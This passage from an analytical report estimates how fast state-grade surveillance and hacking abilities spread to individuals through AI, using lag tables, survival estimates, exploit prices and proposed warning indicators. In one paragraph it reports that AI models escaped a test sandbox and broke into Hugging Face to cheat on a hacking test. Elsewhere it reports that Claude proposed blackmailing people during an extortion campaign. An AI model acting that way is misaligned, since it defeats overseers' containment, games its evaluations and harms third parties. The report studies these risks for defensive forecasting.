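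Defenders found flaws much faster than they fixed them. Aspen Digital describes a scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects in which Anthropic reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers. By 22 May, more than six weeks into the programme, the maintainers had fixed 75, or about one in seven. Several asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up. The pace later picked up, and in June major organisations published about 1,550 serious flaws, more than three times the monthly record from before Mythos Preview (Epoch AI, 2026).

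Each published fix also reveals a flaw that attackers can exploit, as the GLM-5.3 example shows. A burst of fixes can therefore make people less safe for the days or weeks before the updates reach them. Firefox and Chrome now both update weekly, but Epoch's team needed less than two days to produce an exploit. Phones that no longer receive updates remain exposed to every flaw the fixes reveal.

By late October, a run of serious vulnerabilities had become known as "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026), a researcher who writes about open models, saw it as the moment when their cyber risks began to materialise. Most of his evidence concerns disclosed flaws and overworked security teams, and it does not show that open-weight models caused particular break-ins or that anyone used them to spy on individuals.

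### What may lengthen the window

Restricted access is the most common measure. Anthropic and OpenAI both require organisations to register before using the models that are best at hacking. This keeps those models away from most lone individuals and lets the companies watch for misuse and withdraw access. It does not slow a competitor that is training its own model. Baptista and Chen report Z.ai's objection that restrictions favour a few companies, although small security teams and open-source developers need the same tools.

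Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model and the company strengthened its safeguards. The delay was about a tenth of the time between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of GLM-5.3's weights. AISI notes that users can often undo such safeguards once they have the weights.

Moonshot tried to limit the hacking skills of Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights became public on 4 November, by removing cyberattack material from its training. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement. Before the weights came out, Ament and colleagues thought that Kimi K3.1 Pro might be better than GLM-5.3 at writing exploits.

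Removing material from a model's training data is harder to undo than training the model to refuse, because a user has to teach the model what it never learned. No published figure shows how much that would cost for Kimi K3.1 Pro. But hacking overlaps heavily with ordinary programming, so a company that wants its model to write and repair software cannot filter out everything an attacker would find useful. Filtering at Moonshot's level might delay the hardest exploits by some months, but an 81% score suggests it leaves more routine ones within reach.

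The leading models continue to improve. *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement in November that GPT-6 Cyber had reproduced 1,724 flaws in the Linux kernel and written working exploits for 948 of them. Android phones run a modified version of that kernel, though exploits written for ordinary Linux do not automatically work on them. Each such advance opens a new preparation window, and defenders may still be repairing the flaws from the previous advance.

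### The part of the lag that happens in secret

All these lags start from a public date, but laboratories have new abilities before they announce them. GLM-5.3's weights came out less than three months after Anthropic released Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, but almost five months after the announcement of its predecessor, Mythos Preview, in April. The lag is longer still when measured from the earlier internal version that Epoch AI mentions, which was already about as good at hacking as GPT-5.5.

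The part of the lag before public release may be growing. In *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026), Axios reported that both companies hold models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff are debating whether to keep future models for internal use. If the companies do, lags measured from public release will leave out more of the delay, and outsiders will have no start date to measure from. A laboratory's secret lead helps phone owners only if the laboratory uses the model to find flaws and phone makers fix them in time.

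## Estimating how long the spread takes

Past lags range from about one year for advertising data to decades for satellite images. Any estimate of how long the next capability will take to reach individuals has to account for that range and for the capabilities that individuals still lack.

### The recorded lags

The last column of the table shows the number of years from the first known state use to the first demonstration or first public offer, whichever came earlier. A question mark means the date is uncertain. A plus sign means the capability had not reached lone individuals as of December 2026.

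| Capability | First known state use | First demonstration by individuals | First offer to the public | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading texts on a phone the user can handle | 2011? | none before the sale | 2006 | −5 |
| Searching for a stranger's face | 2011? | 2011 | 2016 | 0 |
| Locating a phone through advertising data | 2016? | 2017 | not yet at an affordable price | 1 |
| Remote entry to a phone that lacks updates | 2011? | 2020? | not yet | 9 |
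| Imitation phone mast | 1995? | 2010 | none known | 15 |
| Viewing satellite images of a chosen place | 1960 | none before the offer | 2005 | 45 |
| Ordering a new satellite image | 1960 | none before the offer | 2023 | 63 |
| Remote entry to an updated phone | 2011? | not yet | not yet | 15+ |
| Finding a named person through a city's cameras | 2020? | not yet | not yet | 6+ |

The 2011 date for phones marks NSO's first known sale of Pegasus, but agencies may have broken into phones earlier. For face search, 2011 is the year of the FBI's national pilot, though local police forces may have searched mugshots earlier. The 2020 date for outdated phones marks Ian Beer's attack on nearby iPhones. If a leading specialist shouldn't count, DarkSword's appearance on GitHub in 2026 could be used instead, which makes the lag 15 years.

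The sample excludes GPS tracking, packet injection and identifying pseudonymous writers because there is no reliable date for their first use by a state. It also excludes EternalBlue, which outsiders know about only through a leak, because choosing tools that leaked would overstate how often tools leak.

### Why the lags look too short

Secrecy hides the early years of a tool's use, as it did for more than five years with EternalBlue. The uncertain dates in the table could be off by that much or more, and the error would almost always make them too late.

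People also write more about capabilities that spread. A website that identifies strangers, for example, gets newspaper coverage and lawsuits. Nobody can list all the techniques that stayed secret inside an agency, so any table of this kind overrepresents the ones that spread.

Leaving out capabilities that have not yet reached lone individuals makes this worse. Remote entry to an updated phone has no completed lag to average, but after 15 years without reaching them, its lag is known to be at least that long.

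The table also treats every arrival as permanent, a smaller problem with the opposite effect. FindFace's public app and the phone companies' location sales showed that a capability can reach individuals after a short lag and still be unavailable to them today.

### Counting the unfinished cases

Medical researchers face the same difficulty when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. The usual solution is the *Kaplan-Meier estimate*, which counts each unfinished case for as long as it has lasted and then removes it from the calculation. Each time a capability arrives, one multiplies the share still out of reach by

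1 − (arrivals at that time ÷ cases still waiting just before it).

Consumer phone monitoring came before the known state product, so it counts as an arrival at year 0.

| Years since first state use | Cases still waiting | Arrivals | Share still out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 2 | 7/9 = 78% |
| 1 | 7 | 1 | 78% × 6/7 = 67% |
| 6 | 6 | 0 (city cameras leave the count) | 67% |
| 9 | 5 | 1 | 67% × 4/5 = 53% |
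| 15 | 4 | 1 (updated phones then leave the count) | 53% × 3/4 = 40% |
| 45 | 2 | 1 | 40% × 1/2 = 20% |
| 63 | 1 | 1 | 0% |

The share first falls below half at 15 years, which is the estimated median lag. The seven finished cases alone have a median of nine years, so ignoring the two unfinished ones would shorten the estimate by six years.

Applying the same method to public offers, leaving out demonstrations, gives a median of 45 years. That figure comes entirely from the satellite rows. Only face search and phone monitoring reached the public sooner, and the other five capabilities have not reached it yet.

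Nine cases are too few for a precise estimate. Greenwood's formula, the standard error formula for such a curve, gives a range of 6% to 74% for the share still out of reach after 15 years. The corresponding range for the median is 1 to 63 years. Both ranges are too narrow because they assume nine independent cases, but two rows of the table are about satellites and two are about remote entry to phones.

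Small changes to the table also move the result:

| Change | Estimated median lag |
|---|---|
| None | 15 years |
| Leave out both satellite rows | 9 years |
| Move every uncertain state date back five years | 20 years |
| Add two capabilities still out of reach after 30 years | 45 years |

A state-grade capability has often taken between no time and two decades to reach an individual. Some capabilities may never do so, and two plausible candidates are tapping the internet's main cables and compelling a phone company to hand over records.

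### Are recent lags shorter?

Comparing only finished cases makes recent lags look short, because slow cases from recent years are still unfinished. The three capabilities that states had before 2000 took 15, 45 and 63 years to reach lone individuals, while the four finished cases from 2011 onward took nine years or less. But a capability that a state first used in 2011 cannot have a completed lag of more than 15 years by 2026.

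Comparing the cases over the same length of time is fairer, and all nine have had at least five years. Within five years, three of the six recent capabilities had reached individuals, compared with none of the three older ones. This is weak evidence of a speed-up, because if the date made no difference, all three fast cases would still be recent by chance in 20 of the 84 possible combinations, or about one time in four.

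Secrecy may explain part of the remaining difference, because more is publicly known about the early history of older programmes. Waiting for US licences also lengthened the lag in the satellite cases. Lags have probably shortened where individuals can buy access to systems that companies built for other customers, but these nine cases cannot show that lags have shortened in general.

### When a falling price reaches one person

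Price gives another way to estimate a date. If a price starts at C and halves every H months, it equals C ÷ 2^(t/H) after t months. It falls to a budget B when

t = H × log₂(C ÷ B).

In this example, C is $5 million, the low end of the broker Crowdfense's 2024 offer for an iPhone exploit chain, and B is $5,000, which many people could pay from savings. The price has to fall a thousandfold, or just under ten halvings. RAND's stricter budget of $1,000 for a lone amateur would require 2.3 more halvings.

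The first three rows of the next table use invented rates. The rest show how long the same thousandfold fall would take at rates researchers have measured for AI.

| Rate | Price halves every | Time from $5 million to $5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Fast example | 6 months | 5 years |
| Middle example | 12 months | 10 years |
| Slow example | 24 months | 20 years |
| Running AI at a fixed level of ability, falling 5 to 10 times a year | 3.6 to 5.2 months | 3 to 4.3 years |
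| The same, on six benchmarks, falling 9 to 900 times a year | 1.2 to 3.8 months | 1 to 3.1 years |
| Training a model as good as GPT-3, 2020 to 2022 | 7.2 months | 6 years |
| Cheapest tier of AI models on the market | 13 months | 11 years |
| Middle tier of AI models on the market | 19 months | 15 years |

The fall of 5 to 10 times a year comes from *The Price of Progress* (2025). Epoch AI measured the range of 9 to 900 times and doubts that the fastest falls will last. The GPT-3 figures are cited in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024). GPT-3 took at least $4.6 million of computing in 2020, and two years later a company claimed to match it for a tenth of the cost.

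The two slowest rates come from *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026). They track the price of the models sold in each tier of the market. Those models also improve, so the price of a fixed ability falls faster than these rates. Du found no steady fall in the most expensive tier, so a task that only the newest models can do may stay expensive for a while, although Epoch AI argues that the cost of a given ability drops quickly once a model has it.

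The starting price matters much less than the rate. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026), a compilation of known sales, estimates, as a rule of thumb, that brokers pay 30% to 70% of the maximums they advertise. If the true starting price were 30% of $5 million, or $1.5 million, the 12-month example would end less than two years earlier. Changing H from 12 months to 24 would add ten years.

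Dwarkesh Patel, an American podcaster, made a calculation of this kind in 2026 about AI that watches security cameras. He assumed 100 million cameras in the United States, one picture from each every ten seconds, and a cheap open model. Watching them all would cost about $30 billion a year, and he expected the price to fall tenfold annually. The forecast is too recent to judge by results, but *The Price of Progress* puts a tenfold fall at the fast end of its range. The choice of rate makes an enormous difference after four years:

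| Assumed fall in price | Yearly cost in 2030 |
|---|---|
| Ten times a year (Patel) | $3 million |
| Five times a year | $48 million |
| Half every 13 months (Du's cheapest tier) | $2.4 billion |

Patel was writing about a government, but on his assumptions, paying a model to watch one camera costs about $315 a year. A lone individual with $5,000 could already pay for about 16 cameras to be watched for a year, though getting 16 useful cameras would be difficult.

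The formula gives no usable date when the price is rising. Crowdfense's top offer for an iPhone exploit chain roughly doubled in the five years to 2024. Entering that as a halving time of minus five years gives an answer of minus 50 years, or the mid-1970s, which means only that the price is rising further above the budget on this trend.

Part of the rise may reflect out-of-date price lists. SecurityWeek reports that the head of Operation Zero, the Russian broker, thought its rivals were already paying more in 2023 than they advertised. ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site, points to richer buyers and to faster updates, which shorten an exploit's useful life. *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities*, from the security company AISLE, argues that better tools use up the easy flaws, which raises the price of those that are still hard to find. These explanations can all be true, and none suggests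 that prices will fall soon.

The broker's price is for an exploit that works on whatever phone is current. An exploit for an old version can suddenly become free, as DarkSword did when it leaked, and a smooth curve would not have predicted that either.

### The slowest part sets the date

Most surveillance needs several parts to work together, so the full capability arrives only when the last part does. The chance of having every part by a given year can't be higher than the chance of having the least likely one. If the parts arrive independently, the chance of having them all is the product of their separate chances. Three parts that are each 80% likely by that year have only a 51% chance of all being available.

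The method can also mislead, because people find ways around a missing part. Stalkerware, for example, let anyone with physical access to a phone spy on it without having to break in remotely. The estimates below therefore define each capability narrowly. They are this report's own and are for arrival between 2027 and 2031.

| Target | Slowest part | Chance of a demonstration, 2027–2031 | Chance that an untrained person can buy it, 2027–2031 |
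|---|---|---|---|
| Naming a pseudonymous writer who reveals a lot | a dependable ready-made product | already happened (2026) | 90% |
| Tracking a stranger continuously | access to live cameras or phone data | 20% | 10% |
| Remote entry to an updated phone | a complete exploit chain | 35% | 10% |

**Naming a pseudonymous writer.** The target is someone who posts often about their work and life. This capability will have arrived when an untrained user can buy or download an agent that names at least half of such people and is right in nine out of ten of its answers. Lermen and colleagues' agent already did this cheaply with Hacker News users. Someone still has to package the method and make it work on people who never linked to their LinkedIn page, which seems most likely in 2027 or 2028.

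An estimated date makes no sense for a target who writes carefully, because better models can use weaker clues but not clues that the person never gave.

**Tracking a stranger.** This capability has arrived when a lone individual can follow a stranger through most of a day, to within about a street, without touching their phone, car or belongings. A GPS tracker hidden in a car does not count because it requires access to the car, though it already works for people who have that access. Software can recognise faces, and a cheap model can analyse the footage. The slowest part is getting access to enough live cameras or phone records, which requires more than money.

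City camera tracking has gone six years without reaching individuals. In the survival table, the share still out of reach falls from 67% at year 6 to 53% by year 11, which gives a starting estimate of about a one in five chance that it will reach them in the next five years. A leak of fresh location data or a careless broker could produce a demonstration, so 20% seems reasonable. Lasting public sale is less likely, since suppliers can end it, as the phone companies did, and privacy laws are slowly getting stricter.

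**Remote entry to an updated phone.** Here a demonstration means that someone without exploit-writing expertise uses a model without safeguards to take over a fully updated, current phone for $5,000 or less. The survival table has too few cases to give a useful estimate. It has no arrivals between 15 and 45 years, so the estimated chance over the next five years would be zero.

The parts say more. The chances in this table are again this reference's own.

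| Part | Evidence so far | Chance by the end of 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| Run code through a browser or messaging app | GLM-5.3 did it in Firefox for about $1,000, but $100,000 of attempts on Chrome failed | 80% |
| Escape the sandbox | GLM-5.3 got far enough to read files on a desktop computer | 70% |
| Take over the kernel despite the phone's memory defences | Mythos Preview did it for 8 of 21 published Windows fixes, with no phone tested | 60% |

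Multiplied together, they give 34%. If one advance in AI supplied all of them at once, the chance would be closer to 60%. But phone makers can use the strongest models for months before open-weight models catch up, which lowers the chance. The security company iVerify says AI has made flaws easier to find, but that "for now" turning one into a working iPhone exploit still takes techniques that specialists keep private.

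A product for untrained buyers is much less likely than a demonstration. Its seller would have to replace the exploit chain after each update that broke it, and could earn far more by selling to governments. If a seller appeared in three out of ten cases where the technique existed, the overall chance of such a product would be about 10%.

### What others forecast

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is one of the few organisations to have forecast how AI will affect hacking by different types of actor. Its January 2024 report, *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, covered the following two years. The NCSC calls added ability "uplift" and grades it, from lowest to highest, as minimal uplift, moderate uplift, uplift or significant uplift.

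| Type of actor | Researching targets | Phishing and passwords | Malware and exploits | Moving through a network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly capable states | moderate | uplift | realistic possibility of uplift | minimal |
| Other capable states, companies selling to states, organised crime | moderate | uplift | minimal | minimal |
| Novice criminals, hackers for hire, activists | uplift | significant, from a low base | moderate, from a low base | none |

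The assessment also forecast that all three groups would get better at extracting stolen data and finding what matters in it. Lone individuals fall within the bottom row, if anywhere. The assessment concerns attacks on organisations, so its column on networks has little bearing on someone who wants to read one person's messages.

Some of the forecast is hard to score because its table and text are inconsistent. The table lists a moderate gain for novices in malware and exploits, but according to the text, any gain there would go mostly to people who are already capable. The clearest prediction was that more advanced uses of AI were unlikely before 2025, and no well-known case from 2024 contradicts it. The forecast of no gain for novices in moving through a network didn't hold much beyond the two years it covered. In July 2026, AISI reported that the open-weight GLM-5.2 could get through about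 a third of a simulated network attack.

NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, made bolder predictions. It said AI would almost certainly help attackers exploit known flaws and shorten the time they needed, which was already down to days. The Firefox experiments have since confirmed this, at least in the laboratory. The report also expected novices to become more capable, from a low base, as skilled criminals sold them AI tools as a service.

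The same assessment called fully automated, advanced attacks "unlikely" by 2027, a word that British intelligence analysts use for a chance of about 25% to 35%. On 1 December 2026, however, the NCSC told organisations to rethink their risk in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* explains that two models had solved AISI's hardest simulated attack, in which the testers had planted no flaw. A simulation is not a real attack, and an unlikely event can happen without the forecast having been wrong. Still, the need for skilled people seems to be disappearing sooner than the assessment expected.

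Evidence from real attacks fits the NCSC's main theme, that AI speeds up old methods. On 3 November, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in step with the number of newly found flaws. Three weeks later, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that the NCSC had seen more AI-assisted attacks since September, many of them using cheap open models, but that the weaknesses they exploited were not new.

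So the NCSC has been good at predicting what kind of change to expect, but its judgements about what AI would not do have become outdated sooner. The 35% estimate for updated phones is also a judgement about what AI will not do, so it is more likely to be too low than too high.

NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* extends the projections to 2028. *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that the agency thinks attackers will likely be using AI by then to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale, across the country's essential services. For individuals, the nearest equivalent to this old technology is a phone that no longer gets updates.

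*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a large survey of experts, is less useful for dating the spread. It was a *Delphi study*, in which experts give estimates, read each other's anonymous answers and reasons, and then revise. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts took part, and 214 completed all three rounds. They judged how much harm 24 kinds of AI risk would do by 2030, both if governments and companies carried on as before and if they took practical, cost-effective precautions.

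The experts put the chance of a catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks at 21% without new precautions and 12% with them. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Ten thousand stalkers with better tools would do great harm but fall far short of both figures. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the category combines state weapons programmes with lone actors who misuse ordinary AI tools, so the 21% cannot be divided between the two.

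Nobody can check these estimates before 2030, but there are reasons to think they are too high. The panel gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of catastrophe even with precautions. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher odds than forecasters with good track records do, and that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it. On the other hand, the last round ended about five months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so the experts had not seen the jump in hacking ability that followed.

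## Signs that AI agents are putting surveillance in individual hands

A forecast for 2027 to 2031 is of little use unless people revise it as evidence comes in. News of new models, arrests and alarming demonstrations comes out every week, but much of it would come out whether or not ordinary people were gaining new means of surveillance.

### What makes an indicator useful

A useful indicator is a number that different people would measure the same way. It changes before harm becomes common, which leaves time to act. It also doesn't change when surveillance isn't about to spread, since a measure that always looks alarming can't help predict whether it will.

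*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) sets similar requirements for *tripwires*, abilities that would oblige an AI company to take burdensome precautions once its model had them. Karnofsky wants each tripwire to be specific enough to guide the design of a *limit eval*, the hardest relevant test that is practical to run. One of his examples tests whether a model can walk an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making a chemical or biological weapon. An equivalent test for surveillance would ask an untrained person with an AI agent to name, locate or follow a stranger who had agreed to take part.

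AI companies are unlikely to set a tripwire for surveillance by individuals. Karnofsky looked for threats that could plausibly do more than $10 billion of damage, and spying by individuals rarely does close to that much. Governments, researchers or charities would have to measure this threat instead.

They would also need to know what people could do without AI. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the US think tank CSIS, recommends measuring how much closer a model brings a particular actor to a particular harm than the actor's existing tools do.

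### Eight indicators

The thresholds in this table are proposals, and nobody has tested them.

| Indicator | Measure | Proposed threshold | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a correct name | spending on all attempts ÷ correct names | under $10 at 90% precision, for people who never published their identity | $1.50 to $6 for people who had published it |
| Open-weight lag | months behind the best closed models at hacking | 3 months or less on two separate tests | 4 to 7 months |
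| Task length | expert hours needed for work that an open-weight model finishes in half its attempts | 20 hours | not reached in published tests: one success in ten |
| Novice success | success rate with AI ÷ rate without it, in a randomised trial | at least 2, with chance an unlikely explanation | no trial |
| Ready-made services | unrelated AI agents on public sale that name or track people, with tested accuracy | three, each under $100 a month | none known |
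| Exploit price | one broker's top offer for a current iPhone exploit chain | falls by half and stays there for a year | $5 million to $7 million in 2024, up from $3 million in 2019 |
| Lone operators | share of AI-assisted break-ins carried out by one person | 25% of at least 40 cases in a year | no reliable count |
| Caseloads | share of new stalking cases in which AI helped to find, follow or spy on the victim | 5% | no reliable count |

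Half of the indicators have no usable data, and most of these concern how people use AI models. The best-measured indicators track the models' capabilities.

### Cost, lag and task length

The cost of correctly identifying someone depends heavily on who the targets are. The figure in the table comes from the Hacker News test by Lermen and colleagues. At the same price per attempt, each match Wen and Li verified among Anthropic's interviewees would have cost $29 to $116. A low cost in an easy test could therefore be taken as a warning sign too early.

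Finding out more about someone is cheap once the searcher has a name. In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built an agent that took a few details, typically a full name and an affiliation, and compiled a profile within 10 minutes for under $3. More than 90% of the facts were accurate, though a long profile could still contain several false statements. A person with an academic web page is also easier to profile than most.

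When a closed model gains an ability, the usual lag before open-weight models match it suggests how long people will have to prepare. The lag is a weak warning sign, though, because it has been some months long since at least 2025, and we can't tell from it whether anyone was using the models for surveillance.

CSIS cites a May 2026 finding by Britain's AI Security Institute that the length of hacking tasks that leading models can finish alone was doubling every few months. The strongest public closed models already meet the proposed threshold on the institute's simulated network attack, so an open-weight model could meet it by early 2027, if none has already.

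Leading models have also carried out a real break-in without a person directing it. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal hacking test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get information that helped them cheat on the test. The incident is strong evidence that the models can carry out such break-ins, but not that a lone individual could get the same result, since OpenAI's staff had built the test and supplied the computing.

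### Can novices get results from strong models?

A biology trial gives reason for caution. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly gave half of them access to leading AI models and the other half only the internet. Participants worked alone for eight weeks on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence.

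Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The models had scored highly on biology benchmarks and ran without their usual safety filters, but they often gave wrong DNA sequences or materials. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

AI may still have helped. People with AI got further at 21 of 22 recorded steps, and 69% of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of those without it. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. A trial would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the completion rate from 6.6%.

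Biology also requires manual skill, while most of the surveillance that AI agents can do happens on a computer. CSIS mentions another study, in which non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable plan for recovering a virus. Surveillance, or at least identification and analysis, may be more like writing such a plan than carrying it out.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the trial closest to surveillance, reported in *Beyond Automation*. They matched 40 people in pairs by experience of *penetration testing*, the authorised hacking of a network to find its weaknesses. One randomly chosen person in each pair could use an AI coding agent. Everyone had eight hours to attack an identical test network.

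| | With AI (20 people) | Without AI (20 people) | AI agent alone (one run) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of weaknesses found | 15.3 | 5.6 | 22 |
| Average score for severity | 66 | 27 | 76 |
| Got into the internal network | 13 (65%) | 3 (15%) | no |
| Attacked something off limits | 15 | 2 | yes, 73 times |

AI made a large difference, but the participants were not novices, and the best individual score came from someone working without AI. The agent working alone found more weaknesses than the average participant but never reached the internal network. Scores for models working alone can therefore overstate or understate what a person using the model will achieve.

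No comparable trial seems to exist for surveillance. Such a trial could use consenting volunteers as targets and count correct names, wrong names and hours spent. If 15% of untrained people succeeded without AI, detecting a rise to 30% with AI would take about 120 people per group. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) is a good model for the design because it compares novices with and without AI, experts, and the AI working alone. Testing the AI alone would show whether the user or the model was limiting the results.

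### What is on sale

Ready-made services are the most direct sign that a capability has become *purchasable*. This indicator changes late, but it can still come before common use. Counting websites would overstate the spread, because many stalkerware sellers rebrand the same product and sellers can promise results that the software does not deliver. The threshold therefore requires unrelated services with tested accuracy.

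Exploit prices can be a misleading sign of whether phone hacking is spreading to individuals. In 2020, Zerodium paused buying some iPhone exploits, which suggested a glut, but ordinary people did not become able to hack phones. Prices can also rise while hacking tools spread, as Crowdfense's offers did before the DarkSword leak, because they cover only attacks on current phones. A lasting fall in prices would be stronger evidence of spread if governments were still buying as many exploits as before.

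### Lone operators

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes one criminal who used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to steal data from organisations and extort money. The campaign may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including hospitals, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. Most ransom demands were between $75,000 and $500,000, and a few were higher. Anthropic banned the accounts. It does not report how many victims paid.

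Claude helped to break in, sorted the stolen records and suggested how much to demand. It also proposed blackmailing people whose details were in the files. An agency would employ staff to do this kind of analysis.

The criminal was probably already skilled, since they had given Claude written instructions on their preferred methods. OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat* quotes Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, as saying that such a campaign might once have required a team of sophisticated people. In RAND's terms, AI seems to have let a professional working alone do the work of a criminal group. That is a large change, but it doesn't let someone with no training do the same.

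The breach of Mexican government agencies between December 2025 and February 2026 exposed data that few people outside government ever hold. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* reports that nine agencies lost data, including 195 million identity and tax records and 15.5 million vehicle records with number plates, names and addresses. Mexico has about 130 million people, so the 195 million records probably include duplicates or people who have died. Anyone with the vehicle records could use a number plate to find the owner's name and address, as the police can.

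Cybersecurity Dive reports that the attackers got into several of the victims by manual methods, so they had some skill. Dragos, which investigated the attack on a water utility, found in *AI in the Breach* that the techniques were familiar but the work was much faster. Claude and OpenAI's GPT models did much of the technical labour, and cut the time needed to build attack tools from days or weeks to hours. Claude also found a route towards the utility's control systems, which the attacker had not been looking for, but the attempt to get into them failed.

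The incident is hard to count because sources disagree on how many people were behind it. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) describes a single attacker, while Live Science describes a small group. Trend Micro wrote about an attack on six Mexican government bodies over nine days. This looks like part of the same campaign, but a database could list it as a separate one. Gambit Security, which discovered the breach, published its findings alongside news of $61 million in funding, so it had a reason to make them sound dramatic.

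People have also stolen data on this scale without any known help from AI. In 2024 Cameron Wagenius, a US soldier who was 22 at sentencing, and three alleged accomplices took the call and text records of more than 100 million AT&T customers. Krebs (2026) reports in *U.S. Soldier Gets 70 Months in Prison for AT&T, Verizon Extortions* that the records showed who had contacted whom and when. Wagenius obtained them because some corporate accounts were poorly protected. A rise in large thefts would therefore be weak evidence about AI unless investigators knew how the thieves had worked.

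Automated counts can also misclassify cases. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that collects news of AI incidents. The OECD's *AI Large Language Models Enable Mass Online Deanonymization, Threatening User Privacy* classifies Lermen and colleagues' research as an incident with "realized harm", although it was an experiment. Even in a careful count of 40 cases a year, if the true share of lone operators were 25%, the recorded share could easily fall anywhere between 12% and 38%.

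### Stalkers who used chatbots

Brett Dadig stalked 11 women in several US states between May and November 2025. He turned up at their homes and workplaces, followed them and posted their names and locations online. *Whitehall Borough Resident Pleads Guilty to 11 Counts of Cyberstalking, Interstate Stalking* (2026), from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Western District of Pennsylvania, notes that he relied on a chatbot's advice while doing so. Dadig followed the women himself, but prosecutors alleged that ChatGPT encouraged him to continue his threatening podcast and to visit more gyms to meet women, according to 404 Media's *ChatGPT Told a Violent Stalker to Embrace the 'Haters,' Indictment Says*. In October 2026 a judge sentenced him to nearly four years in prison, according to WPXI's *Convicted cyberstalker sentenced to years in prison for harassing women online* (2026).

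James Florence, an IT professional in Massachusetts, had stalked women since 2008. He broke into their accounts to watch them and used more than 60 accounts of his own to harass them. *Serial Cyberstalker Who Terrorized Women for 16 Years Sentenced to Nine Years* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts, 2025) describes how he later used AI to make fake sexual images and set up at least three chatbots that posed as one victim and told strangers how to contact or find her. AI helped him get other people to harass her, but he already had her details.

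In a lawsuit filed in April 2026, a woman alleges that her former boyfriend used ChatGPT to write false psychological reports about her, which he sent to her family, colleagues and clients. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026) reports her claim that he could not have produced them so quickly or in such numbers without it. She also says that OpenAI had suspended his account over a possible weapons threat and restored it after a human review. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that a judge ordered the company to keep a later suspension in place until a hearing in May. Most of these claims remain unproven in court.

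In these three cases, AI mainly made the harassment worse. None of the published accounts reports that AI identified a stranger, followed a victim or broke into her phone. A caseload indicator that counted every mention of a chatbot would still have risen, so the proposed measure counts only cases in which AI helped with the surveillance itself.

Court cases are also a biased sample. Chatbot companies keep records that prosecutors can use, and these records expose some offenders. *Man Flagged by ChatGPT Pleads Guilty in Stalking Case* (Colton, 2026) describes a case like this in Florida. Someone running an open-weight model at home leaves no such record with a company. Domestic-abuse services may hear of cases before courts do, but their case counts also rise when they get more staff or publicity. Repeating the 2019 US stalking survey with an added question about AI would avoid some of these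 problems, though victims often don't know what the stalker used.

### Would the indicators have worked before?

Two past cases offer a rough test of these indicators. FindFace made face search available to the public in February 2016, and DarkSword became free to download in March 2026. Some indicators need an older equivalent. For example, a small firm catching up with Google can stand in for the open-weight lag.

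| Indicator | Warning before FindFace | Warning before the DarkSword leak |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a result | about 5 years (students identified in 2011) | none |
| Others catching up with the leaders | about 3 months (NtechLab beat Google in a contest) | none, since AI did not cause the leak |
| Task length | no AI agents yet | none, for the same reason |
| Novice trials | nobody ran one | nobody ran one |
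| Ready-made services | none, though FindFace came a year before PimEyes | none |
| Exploit price | not relevant | wrong direction: offers were rising |
| Lone operators | none | about 5 months, if an insider's thefts count |
| Caseloads | none | none |

A warning came five months before DarkSword, when Peter Williams pleaded guilty in October 2025. His case showed that one insider could defeat a supplier's controls, although nothing links him to DarkSword.

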